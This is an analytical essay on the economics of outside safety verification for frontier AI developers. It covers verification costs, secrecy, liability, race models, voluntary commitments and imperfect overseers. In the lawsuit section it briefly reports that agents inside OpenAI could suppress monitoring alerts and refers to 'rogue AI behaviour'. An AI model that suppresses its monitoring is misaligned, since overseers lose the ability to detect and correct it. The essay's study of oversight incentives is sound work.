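Suppose outside checks let a developer earn an extra g on every unit it sells. If it sells q units and verification costs F whatever its size, it gains by adopting when gq > F. Say that F is $1 million a year and that checks add 0.1% to a developer's revenue. A developer with revenue of $20 billion gains $20 million and adopts. One with revenue of $100 million gains $100,000 and doesn't. The break-even point is revenue of $1 billion. (The 0.1% is invented, and nobody seems to have measured the real figure.)

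Large firms have this advantage only if the cost of verification is fixed. The cost may instead grow with size, since a large developer may have more valuable secrets to lose and more customers who could sue. If verification also costs c per unit sold, the condition becomes (g − c)q > F. When c is greater than g, no developer adopts, and the largest would lose the most by adopting. With c at 0.2% of revenue, adopting would lose the $20 billion developer $21 million and the $100 million developer $1.1 million. Whether size encourages adoption therefore depends on which part of the verification cost is largest.

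### Fees, delay, secrets and lawsuits

The evaluators' time is the easiest cost to estimate. *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (Mowshowitz, 2026) describes Apollo Research's pilot at OpenAI as six people working inside the company for four months, or 24 person-months. If we assume that each person-month costs $25,000 to $50,000 with overheads, the pilot costs $0.6 million to $1.2 million. This is close to what Brundage and colleagues expected audits at their two lower assurance levels to cost. Even if OpenAI accounted for only a tenth of the funding linked to it and Anthropic, its share would be about 15,000 times the $1.2 million estimate.

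The developer may not pay for the evaluators' time. METR, a nonprofit that tests frontier models, accepts no compensation for its risk assessments, although companies have given it access and free use of their models, according to METR's *How we recommend assessing risks of loss of control*. In CNBC's *AIs quiet safety gatekeepers are stepping into the spotlight*, Suresh Venkatasubramanian, a computer scientist at Brown University, asked who would pay evaluators and what business model could support them. Evaluators' fees may limit the number of evaluators more than they limit the number of developers who want one.

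Developers also spend their own staff's time on assessments. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* reported that OpenAI's assessors can access source code, training data and monitoring systems, and talk to the engineers responsible. But even if OpenAI assigned one employee to every Apollo evaluator, the total cost would probably be a few million dollars. That could deter a start-up, but it can't explain why a frontier developer would refuse.

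Delay could easily cost more. If a new model brought in an extra $1 billion a year, each week's delay would postpone about $19 million of revenue, many times the cost of Apollo's pilot. The evidence on real delays is indirect, because developers have mostly avoided them. METR's reports on OpenAI's o3 and o4-mini, OpenAI's GPT-5 and Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 all carry the same date as the model's release. METR also expressed concern about how little time it had with o3 and o4-mini, according to TechCrunch's *OpenAI partner says it had relatively little time to test*. So the tests were fitted to the release date, which suggests that developers think delay is expensive or don't expect to learn much from a longer test.

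Testing can also happen earlier. Since GPT-4, OpenAI has given outside testers early versions of its models, according to OpenAI's *strengthening safety with external testing*. This saves time before release, although the version the testers examine may differ from the one customers get. Embedded evaluators, who can work during training, might cause less delay than testers who arrive at the end.

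There is more direct evidence that developers worry about their secrets. Reuters' *Behind AI industry's call for independent reviews* cites people familiar with the talks who said that Anthropic and OpenAI sought significant control over what evaluators could publish, and feared that embedded staff might take proprietary information to rivals. The measures discussed included having employees watch the evaluators work, and barring evaluators embedded at one developer from working at another at the same time. The second measure would make verification more expensive for everyone, because developers could no longer share a small pool of experts. Boise State Public Radio reported that OpenAI also restricts which employees its assessors may speak to freely.

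Control over publication can protect secrets, but it also lets a company suppress embarrassing findings, so these restrictions don't prove that secrets are the real concern. The two motives are hard to separate because, as a person with knowledge of past dealings told Reuters, the information developers most want to protect can be the same information an evaluator needs to judge a model's risk. Anthropic and OpenAI both disputed that they wanted general control. Anthropic said evaluators it had worked with before decide what to publish, though it reserved the right to approve reports by new ones. OpenAI said it redacts confidential information but doesn't seek approval rights over whole reports.

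Legal liability is the newest of these costs, and potentially the largest. On 16 November 2026, California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI over the intrusion at Hugging Face. He wants a judge to make the company change its practices and give up any profits from the conduct he calls risky, according to the Associated Press' *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026). He cited OpenAI's own public disclosures, including its report that agents working inside the company could suppress monitoring alerts and its research finding that more capable models are harder to supervise. Two months earlier, OpenAI had published a disclosure framework promising to err on the side of transparency, according to Reuters' *California takes OpenAI to court over rogue AI behaviour*. Other developers' lawyers could reasonably conclude that disclosing safety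 problems gives prosecutors evidence to use against the company.

But Bonta also accuses OpenAI of a lack of transparency and calls its safety promises deceptive, so a developer that promises a lot and discloses little takes a legal risk too. A developer could reduce both risks by promising less. The case is undecided, and most of the harm it concerns would have been public anyway. It shows that disclosures can end up in a complaint, but we can't tell from it how much they add to what a company eventually pays.

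On this evidence, secrecy has the clearest influence on how developers behave, but liability could cost them more. Neither is a fixed cost, so large developers may not be more willing to adopt verifiable safety commitments, even though they can pay fees more easily.

### When the public expects more of incumbents

Large developers may also face stricter expectations about safety. *Safety vs. Performance* (Jagadeesan, Jordan and Steinhardt, 2024) studies how this affects entry into the language-model market. It assumes that an incumbent damages its reputation more easily than a newcomer, because more people use its product and may discover problems, and because some laws demand more of developers that use more computing power.

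Jagadeesan and colleagues calculate how many training examples a newcomer needs to match an incumbent. In their model, each company trains a linear regression, a simple statistical system, on examples it has labelled. It labels some with the most useful answer and the rest with the safest. These answers differ, so labelling more examples for safety makes the system less useful. Each company must label enough examples for safety to protect its reputation, and the incumbent must label more than the newcomer. Users choose whichever system performs better.

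Suppose the incumbent must label half of its data for safety, while the newcomer faces no safety expectations. On a scale where a system trained only for safety has a performance error of 1, the incumbent's error is (1/2)² = 0.25 even with unlimited data. The newcomer's error shrinks roughly in proportion to N^−0.34, where N is its number of examples and the exponent comes from research on language models. The newcomer therefore matches the incumbent with about 59 units of data, though the theory doesn't determine the size of a unit. If the incumbent had to label only a fifth of its data for safety, its error would be 0.04, and the newcomer would need about 13,000 units.

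When the incumbent's data is also limited, the newcomer's advantage depends on how much data the incumbent has. If the incumbent has little, the newcomer needs about as much. In a middle range, the newcomer's requirement grows as the 0.75 power of the incumbent's data, so if the incumbent collects 16 times as much data as before, the newcomer needs only 8 times as much as before. Beyond that range, more data for the incumbent hardly affects what the newcomer needs.

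The newcomer's advantage shrinks quickly if it faces safety expectations close to the incumbent's. With unlimited data, there would still be a gap between the lowest performance errors the two could reach. Halving that gap multiplies the data the newcomer needs by about 8 at first, and by about 15 or more once the gap is small. If the expectations are identical and the incumbent has unlimited data, the newcomer can never catch up.

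Jagadeesan and colleagues warn that easier entry reduces safety, because the newcomer wins customers by being less safe. They also leave open whether the newcomer would survive for long. Their result may not fully apply to verification. They measure the barrier to entry in data, whereas a newcomer to frontier AI also needs billions of dollars for chips and staff. And in their analysis safety training makes an AI model less useful, which an audit doesn't do by itself. An audit could have a similar effect if it exposed violations that the incumbent then had to fix. In that case, checks on incumbents alone would help newcomers, and incumbents would have a reason to want the same checks for everyone.

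### Do incumbents gain from compulsory checks?

Steven Salop and David Scheffman argued in *Raising Rivals' Costs* (1983) that a firm can profit from a measure that raises its own costs if it hurts rivals enough. Unlike a price war, this strategy doesn't require the firm to sell at a loss. It can work even if the rivals stay in business, because they produce less and the price rises.

Compulsory verification could raise existing firms' profits by deterring entry. Suppose four firms have each paid 30 to enter a market, which then grows from 900 to 1,200. A fifth firm would earn 1,200/36, or about 33.3, which is more than the entry cost, so it enters, and the original four also earn 33.3 each. If a government requires every firm to pay 10 for verification before the fifth firm enters, that firm would have to earn 40 to cover its costs, so it stays out. The original four then earn 48 each, or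 38 after paying for verification, which is about 4.7 more than they would earn without the requirement.

The newcomer stays out in this example because verification adds a third to its entry cost. If verification really costs a few million dollars and entry costs billions, the fee would deter only a newcomer that expected to barely break even. Smaller companies away from the frontier have more reason to worry, but a legislature can exempt them. Reuters reported that a bill before the US Congress would require independent security audits only from developers of the most powerful models. The argument about rivals' costs is more plausible where verification brings delay or legal risk that an established company can survive but a new one can't.

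The industry's lobbying doesn't fit the argument well either. In October 2025, AI companies were pressing Congress to override state AI laws, according to Transformer's *A deal not worth making*. Companies that wanted regulation to burden their rivals would presumably have welcomed those laws. But a company might oppose fifty sets of state rules and still favour a single national set.

Incumbents that support compulsory checks may not be trying to exclude anyone. When their choices are strategic complements, developers may be unwilling to adopt alone even though all of them would gain by adopting together. A rule that binds them all solves this problem without forcing any rival out of the market. Common rules can relieve competitive pressure in this way, including the pressure to release models before a rival does. They may not help if outside checks mainly win customers from rivals, because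 developers could all pay for the checks without gaining customers.

Tsoy (2026), in *Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment*, found that strict safety rules reduce profits and might cause a model provider to leave the market. His main model has a single provider that sells to several competing businesses, so the provider has no rivals that a rule could weaken. It also covers everyday failures such as bad advice, not catastrophes. His result therefore shows that regulation can be expensive for an incumbent, but it doesn't test Salop and Scheffman's argument.

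### Predictions about developers

These explanations can be compared with what developers do:

- If fees are the main obstacle, the refusers should be small companies, and evaluators who charge nothing should win them over. METR's reports on the Chinese developers DeepSeek and Qwen had no company involvement even though METR doesn't charge, but this is weak evidence, because METR may not have asked.
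- If delay matters most, developers should prefer checks that run alongside training, and should cut tests short when a rival is about to release a model.
- If developers mainly fear for their secrets, they should let outsiders test finished models more readily than they let them see training methods. They should also resist evaluators who work for several companies at once.
- If liability matters most, developers should publish less after the California suit, or make vaguer promises. Those with the most customers and money to lose should change the most.
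- If high market entry costs encourage adoption by keeping the number of developers small, the share that adopts should rise when a developer drops out of the frontier and fall when a new one arrives.
- If incumbents support compulsory checks in order to burden rivals, they should oppose exemptions for small companies. If they want relief from competitive pressure, they should care most that the rules bind their closest competitors, and should accept exemptions for companies too small to threaten them.

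## Do rivals match a developer that slows down for safety, or exploit it?

Outside checks can delay a new model, which gives a developer's rivals a chance to get ahead. The rivals might slow down as well, which would make safety choices strategic complements, or speed up to take advantage, which would make those choices strategic substitutes. Besides competing for customers, developers may want to be first with a powerful system and to avoid a disaster that would hurt the whole industry. Economists study these motives in race models, games in which each developer chooses how fast or how carefully to work. Most race models are about safety rather than verification, so they apply to verification only as far as it makes a developer slower or more careful.

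According to *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025), Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman argued in a 2016 paper that competition would force companies or countries to lower their safety standards to go faster. That would explain why every developer in a race might be careless, but not how the others would respond if one became more careful.

*Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* argues that even the fear of a catastrophe may not slow a race. Suppose two developers are competing to deploy a powerful system. There is a 40% chance that the system causes a disaster, whoever deploys it, and each developer loses 200 if it does. If there is no disaster, the winner earns 100 and the loser earns nothing. The average payoff is −20 for the winner and −80 for the loser, so each would rather win. Even if each developer lost 2,000 in a disaster, winning would still be better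 by 60, because the disaster hurts both equally.

The harm from a disaster cancels out only because the disaster is equally likely whoever wins. Suppose one developer cuts its own risk to 10% by being more careful. If that developer wins, its rival loses 20 on average, the same as the rival's average net loss from winning with a 40% risk, so the rival no longer has any reason to hurry.

### Splitting resources between speed and safety

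In *The AGI Race and Existential Risk*, Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn (2026) study a race between several firms to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do a wide range of intellectual work at least as well as people. Each firm divides limited resources between speed, which improves its chance of being first, and safety, which slows it down but lowers the risk of "doom", a catastrophe that would hurt every firm.

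If one firm convincingly commits to more safety and a slower pace, its competitors should slow down too, according to UChicago Harris (2026), a summary from the public policy school where two of the three economists work. This would make safety a strategic complement.

Suppose there are two firms, and one puts a share s of its resources into speed while its rival puts in t. The first firm wins with probability s/(s + t), and if it wins, its AGI causes a disaster with probability s. Winning without a disaster is worth 100, and a disaster costs each firm 100. The first firm's average payoff is then

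100 × [s(1 − s) − (s² + t²)] / (s + t).

In equilibrium, each firm puts 20% of its resources into speed and earns 20, and the chance of disaster is 20%. If one firm commits to putting only 10% into speed, its rival's best response is to match part of the cut and drop to about 15.5%, because the rival is already more likely to win and losing to a careful firm is less dangerous. The chance of disaster falls to about 13%. The committed firm's earnings rise to 22 and its rival's rise to 38, so the rival gains more from the commitment than the firm that made it.

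Once the rival has slowed down, the first firm could earn 27 by going back up to about 18%. Its rival therefore has good reason to doubt the commitment unless something holds the firm to it.

Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues find that splitting a fixed pool of resources among more firms makes the race more dangerous by moving resources from safety to speed. In the invented example, each firm puts 25% of its resources into speed when there are three firms and 29% when there are five. High market entry costs could therefore make a race safer by keeping firms out.

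They also identify a critical market size above which a firm can expect to lose rather than gain from achieving AGI, though firms race anyway. The developers facing a 40% risk of disaster were in this position, since their average payoff was -20 if they won and -80 if they lost. Giving each firm more resources always brings AGI sooner. In a market below the critical size, it may also make AGI safer, because firms can increase both speed and safety, but in a larger market it makes AGI more dangerous.

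Complementarity also means that a public AI project that put safety first could encourage private developers to be more cautious, according to UChicago Harris. Bueno de Mesquita adds that relief from competitive pressure may be one reason firms support regulation. However, the economists claim only that commitments help in some circumstances, and their result depends on firms believing that a rival's catastrophe would hurt them too.

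### Deploying early or learning from a rival

A developer that waits can also learn from what happens to a rival that doesn't. *AI Safety and Competition* (Choi, Jeon and Menicucci, 2026) models this with two firms and two periods. In the first period, each firm either deploys its product or holds it back and tests it privately. Deployment reveals whether a product is safe, and the firm withdraws it if it isn't. A firm that waits decides in the second period whether to deploy, based on its own test and anything it has learned from its rival.

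A firm profits from a safe product and must pay for the harm caused by an unsafe one. If two firms deploy at the same time, they split the market, profits and liabilities equally. If one deploys first, it keeps more than half of the market after its rival arrives. Their products may have similar flaws because developers use similar methods.

Suppose a safe product earns 100 per period for a firm that has the market to itself, and an unsafe one costs it 130. Each product has a 50% chance of being unsafe, and there is a 40% chance that both are safe. Tests are perfect, and a firm that deploys first keeps 75% of the market. These numbers, invented to fit the formulas of Choi and colleagues, give the following payoffs, with A's first:

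| | B waits | B deploys early |
|---|---|---|
| **A waits** | 30, 30 | 20, 25 |
| **A deploys early** | 25, 20 | 22.5, 22.5 |

A loses 5 by deploying early if B waits, but gains 2.5 if B also deploys early. Early deployment is more attractive when B does it too because the firms share the first period's expected loss. The choices are therefore strategic complements, and there are two equilibria, one in which both firms wait and one in which both deploy early. Choi and colleagues call the bad equilibrium, in which both deploy early, a race to the bottom driven by the fear of missing out.

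If the cost of an unsafe product falls from 130 to 110, both firms waiting is no longer an equilibrium. A now gains 5 by deploying early if B waits, and 7.5 if B deploys early. Both firms deploy early and earn 27.5 each, although they would earn 30 each if both waited. Their choices are still strategic complements, but a firm that waited alone would lose 7.5 and its rival would still deploy early. If an unsafe product cost 150, both firms would wait. So even when choices are complements, one firm's restraint may not be enough to make its rival wait.

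The results differ when tests are unreliable and the two products share the same flaws. Suppose there is a 60% chance that both products are unsafe, and otherwise both are safe. An unsafe product costs 100, tests catch only 60% of unsafe products, and a firm that deploys first keeps 60% of the market.

| | B waits | B deploys early |
|---|---|---|
| **A waits** | 0.8, 0.8 | 16, 4 |
| **A deploys early** | 4, 16 | 10, 10 |

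Firm A gains 3.2 by deploying early if Firm B waits, but loses 6 if B also deploys early. These choices are strategic substitutes, meaning each firm has less reason to deploy early if the other does. In each of the two equilibria, one firm deploys early and the other waits to see what happens. The cautious firm exploits its rival by learning from the early deployment, and earns 16 while the rival earns 4.

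Both firms may even wait too long. If tests caught 70% of unsafe products, each firm would earn 4.7 if both waited, slightly more than the 4 it would earn by deploying alone. Neither would deploy early, although their combined profit would be 20 if one did, compared with 9.4 if both waited. Choi and colleagues call this insufficient entry, but they are judging by the firms' combined profits, not the public interest.

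The more general results support the same conclusion. A larger first-mover advantage makes a race to the bottom more likely. When a firm can learn more from its own test than from its rival's experience, the rival's early deployment makes the firm more eager to deploy too. Waiting to learn from the rival becomes more attractive when tests are poor and the products are very similar. A firm can benefit from waiting even if the products have nothing in common, because a rival that deploys an unsafe product has to leave the market.

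This model suits failures that a company can reverse by withdrawing a product. It is less helpful for irreversible disasters, because nobody could safely learn about those by watching a rival deploy its product.

### How the number of developers changes their response

*Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (Gan, 2026) models AI developers in a setting where a catastrophe at any one of them destroys the value of them all. Each developer spends 5% of its computing power on safety research and chooses what additional share to spend on making its AI more capable. Faster progress leaves less time to learn how to make the AI safe. If there is no catastrophe, every developer keeps the value of its business, and one also wins a prize, with better odds for those that finish earlier.

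A developer in this race accepts one more month of delay only if the month reduces the danger by at least

Nr + κ(N − 1)π.

Gan's main example has three developers (N = 3) who discount the future by 0.25% a month (r). The effect of a head start on a developer's odds (κ) is 0.075, and the prize is half of everything the developers stand to gain (π = 0.5). With these values, a developer would accept a month of delay only if it reduced the danger by about 8.3%. Discounting accounts for 0.25 points of this. Another 0.5 points arise because each developer counts only a third of the danger that its own speed adds, and the remaining 7.5 come from the contest for the prize. A common rule that set one pace for all the developers to maximise their joint payoff would accept a month of delay if it reduced the danger by only 0.25%.

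The three racing developers finish in 18 months with a 75% chance of catastrophe, while under the common rule they take 69 months with a 6% chance. If the prize no longer depended on speed, they would take 55 months with a 12% chance. By that measure, the contest for the prize accounts for 91% of the extra risk from racing. That share falls to 39% if Gan first makes each developer take into account all the danger it adds.

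These figures describe a scenario and aren't forecasts. The 75% comes from a worked example by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group. Gan chose the strength of the contest so that developers would spend half their computing power on capability research. The contest's large role therefore comes partly from the assumptions. If the starting chance of catastrophe is 25%, the contest's share averages 44% over the two methods, compared with 65% in the main example.

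In Gan's model, when one developer slows down alone, its rivals' response depends on the prize. The shared danger doesn't determine their response, because each developer's speed adds the same amount of hazard whatever the others do. If N developers start at the same pace, the rivals slow down too when the prize is worth more than N(N − 2) times the business each developer keeps anyway, and speed up when it is worth less. With two developers, any prize is large enough to make the rival slow down. With three, the prize must be worth more than 3 times that business, with four more than 8 times, and with five more than 15 times.

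This condition arises because a better chance of winning can give a developer reasons both to slow down and to speed up. The developer should be more cautious because it has more to lose in a catastrophe. But if it used to be an outsider, it may now be close enough to winning that a month's lead makes a bigger difference, so it also has more reason to race.

Whether a developer matches a rival's slowdown can depend on how many developers are competing. Suppose the prize is worth 3 times the business each developer keeps whether or not it wins. With two developers, each has a 50% chance of winning, and a month's lead raises its expected earnings by 2.25%. If one slows down enough to raise the other's chance to 60%, a month's lead adds only 1.9% to the other's expected earnings, so the other slows down too. With four developers, each starts with a 25% chance, and a month's lead adds 2.41%.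 If one slows down enough to raise the others' chances to 30%, a month's lead adds 2.49%, so the others have slightly more reason to hurry. In Gan's example, however, they couldn't go faster, because four developers would already be using all their available computing power for capability research.

With three developers and the same prize, rivals don't respond to a small slowdown by one developer, but they partly match a large one. If one developer cuts its capability research almost to nothing, the others reduce theirs from 50% of their computing power to 35%. The chance of catastrophe then falls from 75% to 57%, which is about 27% of the reduction that a rule holding all three to the first developer's pace would achieve.

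Investing in safety research can also weaken the reason to slow down. If every developer raises the share of its computing power devoted to safety research from 5% to 25%, each month of delay prevents less harm, and racing developers put all the rest into capability research. The chance of catastrophe still falls, to about 54%, but it would be 4% under a common rule with the same share for safety. Gan therefore expects the White House document of September 2026, whose signatories promised outside auditing but set no limit on speed, to leave the race as fast as before.

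### A race played in rounds

In the race in *To regulate or not*, teams choose between safe and unsafe work each round, so a developer can respond to its rival's last choice. *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, by Elias Fernández Domingos and The Anh Han, uses a two-player version. Safe work moves a player one step forward, and unsafe work moves it one and a half. Each round, the players divide 4 points in proportion to their steps, and a player who works safely loses 1 point.

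| | B works safely | B works unsafely |
|---|---|---|
| **A works safely** | 1, 1 | 0.6, 2.4 |
| **A works unsafely** | 2.4, 0.6 | 2, 2 |

Whatever B does, A earns 1.4 more from unsafe work. Within a single round, then, the players' choices are neither complements nor substitutes.

The interaction comes from how the race ends. The race lasts at least five rounds, with a 20% chance of stopping after the fifth and after each later round, so it averages nine. The player who has moved furthest wins 100 points, and players who tie share them. Only a player who wins or ties can suffer a setback, which makes them lose everything. The chance of a setback is the fraction of rounds that player worked unsafely, multiplied by a maximum risk.

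Suppose each player must choose at the start to work always safely or always unsafely, and the maximum risk is 60%. Two safe players each earn 59, with 9 from the rounds and 50 from half the prize. An unsafe player racing a safe one would earn 121.6 without a setback, but averages only 40% of that, or about 48.6.

| | B always safe | B always unsafe |
|---|---|---|
| **A always safe** | 59, 59 | 5.4, 48.6 |
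| **A always unsafe** | 48.6, 5.4 | 27.2, 27.2 |

Working safely raises developer A's payoff by 10.4 if developer B is also safe, but lowers it by 21.8 if B is unsafe. The choices are strategic complements, meaning each developer has more reason to be safe when the other is. It is an equilibrium for both to be safe, and also for both to be unsafe.

Whether this happens depends on the maximum risk p. Both-safe is an equilibrium if 59 is at least 121.6(1 − p), which means p is at least about 0.515. Both-unsafe is an equilibrium if 68(1 − p) is at least 5.4, which means p is at most about 0.921. So both-unsafe is the only equilibrium below 0.515, and both-safe is the only one above 0.921. Between the two values, each player does best by matching the other.

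The choices are complements at every risk above zero, meaning that a player gains more from working safely when its rival does too. Facing a safe rival instead of an unsafe one adds 53.6 points to a player's score: 50 from the prize and 3.6 from the rounds. A safe player always keeps these points, while an unsafe player loses them if it suffers a setback. A safe rival therefore raises the gain from safe work by 53.6p, where p is the probability of a setback. Outside the middle range of risk, this effect is too small to change what either player does.

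These thresholds no longer hold if players can respond to each other during the race. A player can work unsafely in the first round and then copy its rival's previous choice. Against a rival that always works safely, it works unsafely once, stays half a step ahead and wins. In a nine-round race with a maximum risk of 60%, its chance of a setback is only about 7%, and it earns about 103 on average. Always working safely is therefore not an equilibrium strategy at any of the three risks that Fernández Domingos and Han studied (10%, 60% and 90%). At 90%, the only equilibrium among the four strategies they considered is to start safely and then copy the rival, which means working safely for as long as the rival does.

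This exploitation of an unconditionally safe player depends on the whole prize going to whoever is ahead, even by half a step. If the leader won only slightly more than its rival, a player would gain much less from a single unsafe round.

### The experiment

Fernández Domingos and Han had people play this game for money. They recruited 471 participants through Prolific, a website that pays people to take part in research, and 340 finished. Each played a company in a technology race against another participant and saw both players' choices after every round. The prize was worth £2. The maximum risk of a setback was 10% for one group of pairs, 60% for another and 90% for a third.

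The researchers had preregistered two predictions: that people would work more safely at 90% than at 60%, and that people's attitudes to risk, measured by a choice between gambles, would predict how they played. The data supported neither.

| Maximum risk | Participants analysed | Unsafe choices from round 2 on |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 97 | 64% |
| 60% | 105 | 56% |
| 90% | 136 | 56% |

The 10% group differed from both the 60% and 90% groups by about a third of a standard deviation, while those two hardly differed from each other. This fits the thresholds for players with fixed strategies, since 60% and 90% are both in the middle range. The support is weak, though, because a game with two equilibria is compatible with many mixtures of safe and unsafe play.

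The groups differed in more than their level of risk. The researchers added the 10% group after seeing how the first participants behaved. South Africans made up 69% of it, compared with 23% of the 60% group and 43% of the 90% group. In regressions that controlled for nationality and other characteristics, the level of risk had no statistically significant effect.

Participants seemed to respond much more to each other, but the estimated strength of the response depends on the method. After a rival's unsafe choice, the odds of an unsafe reply more than doubled (coefficient 0.86). When the researchers let the effect vary with the participant's position and own previous choice, the odds rose by about 90% for a participant who had worked safely and was about level with the rival (coefficient 0.64). In a similar regression that also allowed some pairs to be less safe than others throughout, the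 coefficient was 0.28 and narrowly missed statistical significance (p = 0.057). Some of the apparent matching may therefore reflect lasting differences between pairs.

The evidence for the claim in the paper's title, that falling behind makes people less safe, is weaker. After a round in which both players had worked safely, a participant's odds of making an unsafe choice were about 26% lower for each step they were ahead (p = 0.048). The effect was smaller and not significant without an adjustment for the participant's first choice in the game (p = 0.11). Participants who had just worked unsafely against a safe rival were, if anything, more likely to work unsafely again when they were further ahead. The researchers had not planned any of these tests of how players respond to the race, and they warn that the results don't establish cause and effect.

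A laboratory game can isolate the effect of a rival's conduct on people's choices. This one suggests that people often respond to a rival, even when a setback could wipe out their earnings. It doesn't measure how strongly a company would respond. A developer's managers answer to shareholders, customers and regulators, and they may lose billions of dollars by waiting, whereas the participants could earn at most £5 on top of their fixed payment. A setback in the game also hurts only the player who suffers it, so the experiment doesn't test how people behave when one developer's mistake could harm everyone.

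### Which assumptions lead rivals to match

Rivals tend to match a developer's caution when it makes rushing less rewarding for them. This happens if they fear a catastrophe at another company and believe the careful developer is less likely to cause one. It also happens if unsafe work puts a winner's gains at risk, because a slower rival then leaves them with more to lose. Rivals are more likely to exploit a delay in a crowded race with a modest prize, where one developer's delay gives each of the others a realistic chance of winning. They may also do less safety work when another developer does more, if tests are poor and their products share the same flaws, because each would rather let somebody else find those flaws.

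Frontier AI has some features from each list. Developers use similar methods, and the prize for leading could be enormous. But Gan's condition is harder to meet with more competitors. With six developers, the prize would have to be worth more than 24 times the business that each keeps anyway before the others would match a small slowdown. A developer would be taking a risk by counting on rivals to match it, and even in the models where rivals do slow down, they mostly slow down less than the developer that went first.

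None of this gives rivals a reason to react to an outside check that causes no delay and leaves the developer's conduct unchanged. An evaluator embedded during training may come close to being such a check. The race models are more relevant to a promise to hold back a model until it passes a test, because a developer that keeps that promise can lose its lead.

Rivals also need to know that a developer has really slowed down before they can match it. Participants in the experiment saw each other's choices after every round, but AI developers usually have to rely on what their competitors announce.

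## What does verification add to a promise?

At the World Economic Forum in January 2026, Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, said he thought he would advocate a pause if he knew that every competitor would pause too. Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, agreed, but added that an enforceable agreement was very hard to achieve. *Racing to Ruin* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) quotes this exchange to introduce the coordination problem. Hassabis's answer depends on knowing what competitors will do, and he can't know that from their announcements alone.

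Suppose two developers compete for a prize worth 100 if won at the pace of safe work. Unsafe work is one and a half times as fast, and winning sooner raises the prize's value to 150. However, an unsafe winner has a 60% chance of a setback that wipes out its earnings. If both developers work equally fast, they share the prize.

| | B works safely | B works unsafely |
|---|---|---|
| **A works safely** | 50, 50 | 0, 60 |
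| **A works unsafely** | 60, 0 | 30, 30 |

Both developers would rather earn 50 than 30, so both might promise to work safely. But A gains 10 by breaking its promise if it believes B's, and 30 if it doesn't. The promises leave the payoffs unchanged, so both work unsafely.

A promise alone can be enough when neither developer would gain by breaking it, as in some games of strategic complements. Even then, a developer that plans to work unsafely might promise safety to make its rival slow down, so the rival has reason to doubt the promise.

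Verification can change the payoffs. If B can find out that A has broken its promise, B can stop working safely too, which limits what A gains. B can also make its safety conditional on A's, or penalise A for cheating.

### Agreements with a penalty for cheating

Han, Lenaerts and colleagues (2021), in *Voluntary safety commitments provide an escape from over-regulation in AI development*, add agreements of this kind to the race in *To regulate or not*. Before racing, each developer may offer to commit to safe work. The agreement takes effect only if both commit, and a developer that refuses can work unsafely without penalty. There are five strategies:

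| Strategy | Offers to commit? | What it does |
|---|---|---|
| Punisher | Yes | Works safely under an agreement and unsafely without one; punishes a partner that cheats |
| Non-punisher | Yes | Does the same, but never punishes |
| Cheat | Yes | Always works unsafely |
| Open risk-taker | No | Always works unsafely |
| Independent safe developer | No | Always works safely |

With the payoffs above, two punishers earn 50 each. A punisher that meets an open risk-taker works unsafely too, and each earns 30. Two open risk-takers also earn 30 each. A punisher therefore earns more than an open risk-taker would against another punisher, and the same against an open risk-taker. It also avoids the payoff of 0 that a developer gets by working safely alone.

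Cheats can still spoil the arrangement, because a cheat earns 60 from a partner that keeps its promise and doesn't punish. In the model, punishment slows both the cheat and the punisher. Suppose it cuts the cheat's speed from one and a half steps a round to half a step. A punisher that loses 0.3 of its usual one step still moves 0.7 and soon overtakes the cheat, but one that loses the full step stops, and the cheat slowly wins. Han and colleagues found that some cheats survive when punishing slows the punisher this much.

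They reached their results by simulating how strategies spread through a population of 100 players, who copy more successful players and occasionally try something new. With unsafe work one and a half times as fast, the outcome depends on the risk of a setback, p:

- Below about 33%, two unsafe developers earn more than two safe ones, because 75(1 − p) is greater than 50. Open risk-takers become the most common type.
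- Between about 33% and 78%, two safe developers earn more, but without agreements or punishment, unsafe work tends to spread. When agreements are possible, punishers dominate the lower part of this range, and independent safe developers dominate at higher risks.
- Above about 78%, safe work spreads without any agreement.

The upper limit comes from comparing the average payoffs of safe and unsafe work against a rival that is equally likely to be safe or unsafe. Safe work earns 50 against a safe rival and 0 against an unsafe one. Unsafe work earns 150(1 − p) and 75(1 − p) respectively, so safe work earns more on average when p is above about 78%.

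An institution could punish cheats instead of leaving this to their partners. Han and colleagues found similar results in that case, though a penalty of only half a step worked less well in the middle range. This is unsurprising because a cheat that loses half a step still moves as fast as a safe developer. They also found that punishing all unsafe work, whether or not the developer had promised to be safe, led to what they call over-regulation. It discouraged unsafe work even when the risks were low and both developers would earn more by taking them.

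That conclusion is based only on what the developers earn. If a setback would also hurt the public, a risk that is profitable for two developers may still be a bad one, and a developer that honestly refuses to commit faces no punishment for taking it. The model also assumes that somebody notices every breach.

### When an overseer can miss a breach

*Both Eyes Open* (Bova, Di Stefano and Han, 2023) models unreliable detection. In the model, a government requires every AI company to use a private overseer. A competent overseer detects unsafe work with some probability, and an incompetent one never does. Companies can see whether their overseer is competent before they decide whether to work safely, so some work safely only when it is.

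An overseer that catches an unsafe company slows it to half the safe pace, which leaves it a one-in-three chance of beating a safe rival. If we apply this to the example with a 60% risk, and assume that two unsafe companies earn nothing if the overseer catches both, one developer's average payoffs are as follows:

| Detection rate | Safe, against a safe rival | Unsafe, against a safe rival | Safe, against an unsafe rival | Unsafe, against an unsafe rival |
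|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 50 | 60 | 0 | 30 |
| 30% | 50 | 52 | 20 | 27.3 |
| 50% | 50 | 46.7 | 33.3 | 22.5 |

A 30% chance of detection makes cheating less profitable, but unsafe work is still more profitable than safe work, whatever the rival does. A weak check may therefore have no effect on behaviour. Once the detection rate passes about 38%, safe work becomes more profitable whatever the rival does.

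Bova and colleagues found that, across many levels of risk and speed, a detection rate of about 60% brought companies' choices closest to what would benefit them most as a group. Higher rates also deterred risks that would have benefited the group, but they become easier to justify if disasters would do enough harm to outsiders.

Overseers also need a reason to be competent. Suppose competence costs an overseer 1, and the government pays 1.2 for each unsafe company it catches. Companies that fear a competent overseer behave safely, so the overseer catches nobody and loses 1. An incompetent overseer also catches nobody, but it has spent nothing and breaks even. Overseers therefore stop investing in competence, and the companies go back to working unsafely.

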